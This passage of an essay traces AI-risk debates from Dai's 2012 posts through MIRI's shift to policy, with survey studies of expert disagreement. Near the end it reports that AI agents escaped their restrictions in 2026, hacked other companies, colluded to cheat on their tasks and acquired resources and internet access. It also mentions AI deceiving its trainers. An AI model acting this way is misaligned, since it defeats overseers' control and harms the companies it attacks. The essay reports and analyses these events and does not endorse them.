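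Dai (2012), in *Strong intuitions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, asked what a bystander should make of this. Dai guessed that bystanders already estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are, usually without noticing, and combine the two positions accordingly. For example, a bystander might give three times as much weight to someone who puts the chance of disaster at 90 per cent as to someone who puts it at 10 per cent, and arrive at 70 per cent. Dai suggested doing this deliberately. Useful information would include the mental process that probably produced each intuition, how many people share it, and how often each person's intuitions have been right before. The participants could help by disclosing these facts about themselves and, when making an important decision, could even treat their own intuitions as a bystander would.

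So for Dai, a belief's origin is evidence when the argument for the belief doesn't fully support it. This seems right, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's rule wherever an argument is complete. If an argument shows only that a claim "might plausibly" be true, a listener who accepts it as "almost certainly" true is partly relying on the speaker's judgment, so it is sensible to ask how the speaker came to believe it.

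The comments under Dai's post show how hard that is to do well. Dmytry rated Goertzel above the Institute because Goertzel worked on real designs and admitted that he was guided by intuition. Dai had also taken Goertzel more seriously after the admission. But Dai pointed out that Goertzel had run an AI company with more than a hundred employees during the dot-com boom, and still believed afterwards that only the crash had kept him from success. This was the kind of track record Dai wanted people to use, and it counted heavily against Goertzel's sense of how close he was. Dmytry also dismissed the Institute's researchers as people without degrees, but Dai checked the staff list and found that only one of the eleven had no degree.

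Another commenter argued that mathematicians can trust their intuitions about topology because they have tested them against thousands of examples, but nobody had a superhuman AI to test their intuitions against. Past accuracy was the best item on Dai's list, but there was almost no record of it on the question that mattered most.

### What studies of the disagreement have found

Researchers have since tried to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and generalist forecasters gave very different estimates of the danger. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people from the two camps for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find the source of their disagreement. According to the institute's *Results from an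 adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

Neither group moved much toward the other. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The researchers doubted that misunderstanding or lack of effort explained the lack of movement. They gave more weight to different expectations about the long term and to basic differences in outlook, such as how fast the world usually changes and how far to trust a theoretical argument about something unprecedented.

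The groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in wellbeing. The sceptics put it at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), called this a surprising conclusion. The result suggests that many of the sceptics accepted that AI could go very badly and disagreed mainly about how soon. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Twenty-two people are too few to represent either camp, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments.

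*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025), a more recent survey, seems at first to support that idea. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly one in ten was a safety researcher. They rated their familiarity with various technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Each then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

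Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, while people in the other saw it as an agent that might resist. Those in the first cluster tended to know less of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the Bostrom thesis that Goertzel disputed, or knew only the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

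The survey data support only a modest version of this claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship that supported the survey, and they were both the best informed on these terms and the most worried. Reading the passages, which took less than five minutes, barely changed anyone's opinion. If ignorance were most of the problem, the passages might have changed opinions a little more, though people can't learn much in five minutes.

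Neither study measured motive. Field's results by occupation come closest to testing it, and they don't fit a simple explanation based on self-interest. People in industry were the most inclined to say that others overstate the risks, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But they were also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time, slightly less so than the safety researchers themselves. The smaller groups had so few people that none of these averages is precise. Together, the two studies suggest that the disagreement comes mostly from different background assumptions and partly from unfamiliarity. They provide no evidence that motive plays a part, though they don't rule it out.

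### The Mechanize essay

People on both sides have kept explaining each other's views anyway. In November 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate software engineering and eventually all valuable work, attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complained that the book's theory made no predictions about present-day AI that could turn out wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its real goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. The founders replied that one could say the same about a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

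They also disputed the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They thought this made it more like learning in a brain, and that its results should be easier to predict. Like the surveyor's calculation, this argument may be wrong, but a reader who knows some biology and machine learning can examine it without asking who stands to profit.

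Barnett and colleagues went further and called the book's method "more theology than science", saying it relied on parables and long chains of reasoning about ideal beings and ended in an apocalypse. They said they didn't want to dismiss their opponents as religious leaders, but the comparison adds little to the complaint about missing evidence except an unflattering resemblance to religion.

When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, a commenter named Nick Laing called its arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them "in good faith", because the founders' business, Mechanize, depended on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard answered that this logic "cuts both ways", since MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and might lose its donations if he announced that the danger was small. Others replied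 that such a salary was ordinary in the AI industry, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

Barnett joined the discussion and conceded part of this. He thought it implausible that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views, and more plausible, at least from the outside, that it had shaped his own. But he had argued against AI pessimism in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. One reader objected that a person who reasons from a motive usually deceives himself first, and may go to great lengths to keep his story consistent. That is true, but it also means that almost nothing Barnett could say would clear him. He and his co-founders had made the same objection to the theory of hidden goals in AI.

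Other commenters addressed the demand for evidence in the essay by Barnett and colleagues. One argued on the forum's page for the essay that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so their absence today proves little. If a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, a more capable machine might work it out too. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts only experiments. But it supports only the conclusion that superhuman AI might be deadly, while the book's title says that everyone dies. Goertzel had pointed to the same gap in 2012.

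## What happened to the plan and its rivals

Dai had gathered that most people at the Singularity Institute, with the possible exception of Yudkowsky, thought Friendly AI should be studied before deciding whether it was too dangerous to pursue. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Dai found this sensible but worried that the study could also do harm.

The researchers might overrate their own abilities and judge the design safer than it was. After years of work on the theory, they might be unwilling to abandon it, or too fond of being Friendly AI researchers to stop. If the team did give up, anyone who disagreed could leave with the dangerous knowledge and start a rival project. That could happen even if most of the team were sensible. If each of ten members independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do so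 would be about 40 per cent.

Commenters suggested safeguards, such as testers whose only job is to find faults, or two teams that work separately and compare mistakes, as publishers do with proofreaders. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 errors and another finds 15, including 12 of the same ones. The second reader caught 60 per cent of the first reader's errors, so their 15 are probably about 60 per cent of all the errors, which makes about 25 in total. Together the two found 23, so about two remain. But the method works only if the readers miss errors independently, and another commenter pointed out that separate teams of programmers do not make their mistakes independently. Researchers who had all learned the subject from Yudkowsky's essays might well have missed the same errors.

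### The exchange of 2013

Muehlhauser replied under the post in September 2013, by which time the Institute had become MIRI. He said MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team and asked whether Dai's question mattered yet. Dai thought it did, because the safeguards would slow a careful project and at least double its cost, while careless projects carried on as before. He added that MIRI's workshops might attract clever people who would drift into making AI more capable because they found the problems interesting. He also asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous. Dai thought that promoting Friendly AI research probably did net harm, or at least had a highly uncertain effect.

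Muehlhauser defended MIRI's research even though he thought there was only a slim chance that any non-profit would build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built ordinary AI. He argued that the research was worth doing because it brought able people to the subject and would reveal how hard the problem was, which parts outsiders could do and which parts were safer to keep secret. He also argued that an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would surely be better than one with 40.

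Dai wasn't even sure of that. A small error might turn a good goal into one that produces suffering, so an AI that narrowly missed being Friendly could be worse than one with no interest in people. Muehlhauser said Dai had persuaded him of this in an earlier discussion. He thought research on Friendly AI was the best way to learn how large the risk was, but this was the kind of research that had originally worried Dai.

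They also disagreed about secrecy, or at least its effects. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky and a colleague, Carl Shulman, had worked out many strategic arguments years earlier but hadn't written them down, despite his many attempts to get them to. Dai called this crazy because nobody outside MIRI could check the arguments its plans depended on.

In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai asked how any team could be confident enough to switch on a Friendly AI. The AI would depend on many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world forever, but philosophers had fully solved almost no major problem. One reader objected that philosophy looks unsuccessful only because the problems it solves become sciences. Dai replied that people could check the answers to most of those problems by proof or experiment, which did not seem to be true of the problems in Friendly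 AI.

Yudkowsky expected the real answers to the philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once the confusion was gone, and he did not think he could infer much about his own chances from the failures of philosophers who worked quite differently. Dai feared "that you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that Yudkowsky would fail and waste his donors' money. Paul Christiano, a researcher who then worked with MIRI, doubted that safety required solving these problems. He thought people might build machines that left them in control and able to go on thinking. Dai answered that less patient people would deploy their machines first.

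Another commenter mentioned two alternatives, training safety experts for many different AI projects and pushing for regulation. Dai said that both sounded good and that MIRI should move resources into them. MIRI made regulation a priority about ten years later.

### How MIRI changed course

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky still described the mission as "just go do it". He was talking to Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to general AI was a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add a Friendly design to such a system afterwards. If both were right, MIRI's theory would help only if a careful team built general AI first, which Muehlhauser had just called unlikely.

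Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, described MIRI's later work in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024). MIRI worked on the theory of ideal agents from 2013, and in 2017 it began a new research programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and communications, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

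Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had listened more than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Bourgon still thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan looked worse to him. A colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. MIRI had given up on building Friendly AI soon but still wanted it eventually, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

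MIRI (2025) described its work since about 2022 as "raising an alarm", with only a small amount of alignment research continuing in-house. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

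Donors supported the new direction, though not all at once. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that an appeal for $6 million raised $3.4 million, and that two large gifts, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, then helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves. By November 2026 MIRI was running an advertising campaign. The LessWrong user rcc complained in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the campaign's video made no argument at all, since it never explained what superintelligence was or why it would kill anyone. Critics in 2012 had objected that the Institute's arguments were too long and too specific.

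### The seven proposals since 2012

That proposal came about more fully than any other, because mainstream AI research has produced the systems people now use. But it also included trusting the researchers to know what they were doing, and many of them are now worried. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. More recently, according to MIRI, heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown.

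AI that does not act on its own also arrived, but it did not stay that way. In the thread under *Against "AI risk"* (2012), Dai warned a commenter that somebody could use the design of a harmless program to build one that acted in the world. The commenter answered by imagining 2022, when people would have powerful problem-solving programs with no will of their own, because adding one would be wasted effort. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, mostly answered questions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by 2025 companies were selling agents that could carry out hours of programming work. Customers evidently found that ability useful. Karnofsky was right that a very capable program could run as a tool, but companies still turned such programs into agents.

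Computer security has become a main part of AI safety work, partly because AI is good at breaking it. Yudkowsky and his co-authors report that in March 2026 Anthropic found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, and began a project the next month to prevent a security crisis. In May agents at OpenAI started to escape their restrictions, and in July some of them hacked other companies. Nobody has yet built the defences Szabo hoped for, which would hold however clever a hostile program was. These events fit Dai's view that attackers have the advantage, though they don't prove that better defences are impossible.

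MIRI itself now wants better laws and institutions most. Its staff have advised on the European Union's AI rules and testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for limits on the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions. No treaty to halt the race has followed. Such a treaty would also depend on security, since governments would need tamper-proof ways to check how others were using their chips.

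Neither mind uploading nor intelligence amplification has arrived on the scale Dai had in mind. But according to Bourgon's update, Yudkowsky and Soares now believe that people should not attempt the technical problem with their present abilities. They would rather enhance human minds first, for example by uploading, and have the smarter people solve it. This is very close to the position Dai took against the Institute in 2012.

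One reader of the update argued that work on uploading should start before any pause in AI, so that researchers would be ready to use the pause. Another answered that uploading was many decades away and that embryo selection would need several generations, while dangerous AI was probably only a few years off. A third feared that even a kind person, once uploaded and running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident. Slow progress is what one would expect if Dai's hopes came from not knowing the details, but also if hardly anyone funded the work, so we can't infer from it how much of Dai's optimism was mistaken.

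The advice to stop worrying and pursue more mundane goals has been harder to defend since 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They could all be wrong, but anyone who gives this advice now has to explain why the people building AI disagree with it.

### Coming about is not the same as helping

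Mainstream AI research would rank first and uploading last if the proposals were judged only by whether they came about. That ranking doesn't show whether a proposal reduced the danger, or whether the people who supported it in 2012 had good reasons.

Companies developed AI because it was useful and profitable, and they would have done so whatever anyone on LessWrong recommended. A person who foresaw this made a good forecast, but the same forecast could have been a reason for alarm. A great deal of security work doesn't show that the world is safer, since a town may employ many firefighters because it has many fires. To know whether the work reduced the risk, we would have to know what would have happened without it. No one managed uploading, though it might have helped a great deal.

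A proposal's success is also weak evidence that its supporters had good reasons. If careful thinkers back a successful proposal 60 per cent of the time and careless ones 40 per cent of the time, and a supporter was equally likely to be either, one success raises the chance that they were careful only from 50 to 60 per cent. Comparing the reasons themselves is more useful. Hanson thought better laws could improve the transition to advanced AI, and Szabo trusted law because centuries of real disputes had refined it. MIRI wants a new worldwide prohibition to take effect before the first fatal mistake, so its change of mind does little to support either man's argument. Its leaders' turn toward enhancement supports Dai's argument more directly, because they also think that present-day people are not clever enough.

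MIRI's leaders eventually came round to two of the seven proposals, but this could have happened even if critics had made their suggestions at random, as the model of noisy critics would predict. The seven covered most of what anyone could do about AI, so almost any new strategy would have matched one of them.

### The plan and the danger

The critics have a strong case against the plan. MIRI spent years on research and then concluded that neither it nor anyone else was likely to succeed in time. Karnofsky had warned that other kinds of AI might transform the world first, and that a theory from 2012 might barely apply to them. MIRI now stresses that companies grow their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a carefully constructed machine. MIRI's two best-known thinkers now hold, as Dai did in 2012, that present-day people should not attempt the task.

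However, a long shot can be worth trying even if it fails. MIRI never got as far as building the machine, so the critics' worst fear, that the team would create an unfriendly AI by accident, did not come true. Dai's charge that the research would bring dangerous AI closer is harder to judge. Today's systems came from machine learning, not MIRI's mathematics, which suggests that the theory itself did little to speed them up. But the subject may still have attracted people who went on to build AI, which was the other route Dai described.

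The Institute has a strong case that it was right about the danger. It warned about AI that pursued the wrong goals long before AI was advanced enough to cause much worry, and people who know the technology well now share the concern. According to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, the agents that escaped in 2026 worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources and internet access. The Institute had expected much this sort of behaviour, based on the theory of useful intermediate goals. Goertzel had doubted that the theory would apply to carefully engineered machines, which these agents were not.

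The escapes did not kill everyone, and nobody has yet built the superhuman AI in the Institute's main prediction. AI has advanced over several years at several competing companies, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a sudden leap by one machine. In 2013 Dai gave these two possibilities about equal odds and expected a terrible outcome from either. Dai, Karnofsky and others on the list could therefore accept nearly everything the Institute said about the danger and still reject its plan.
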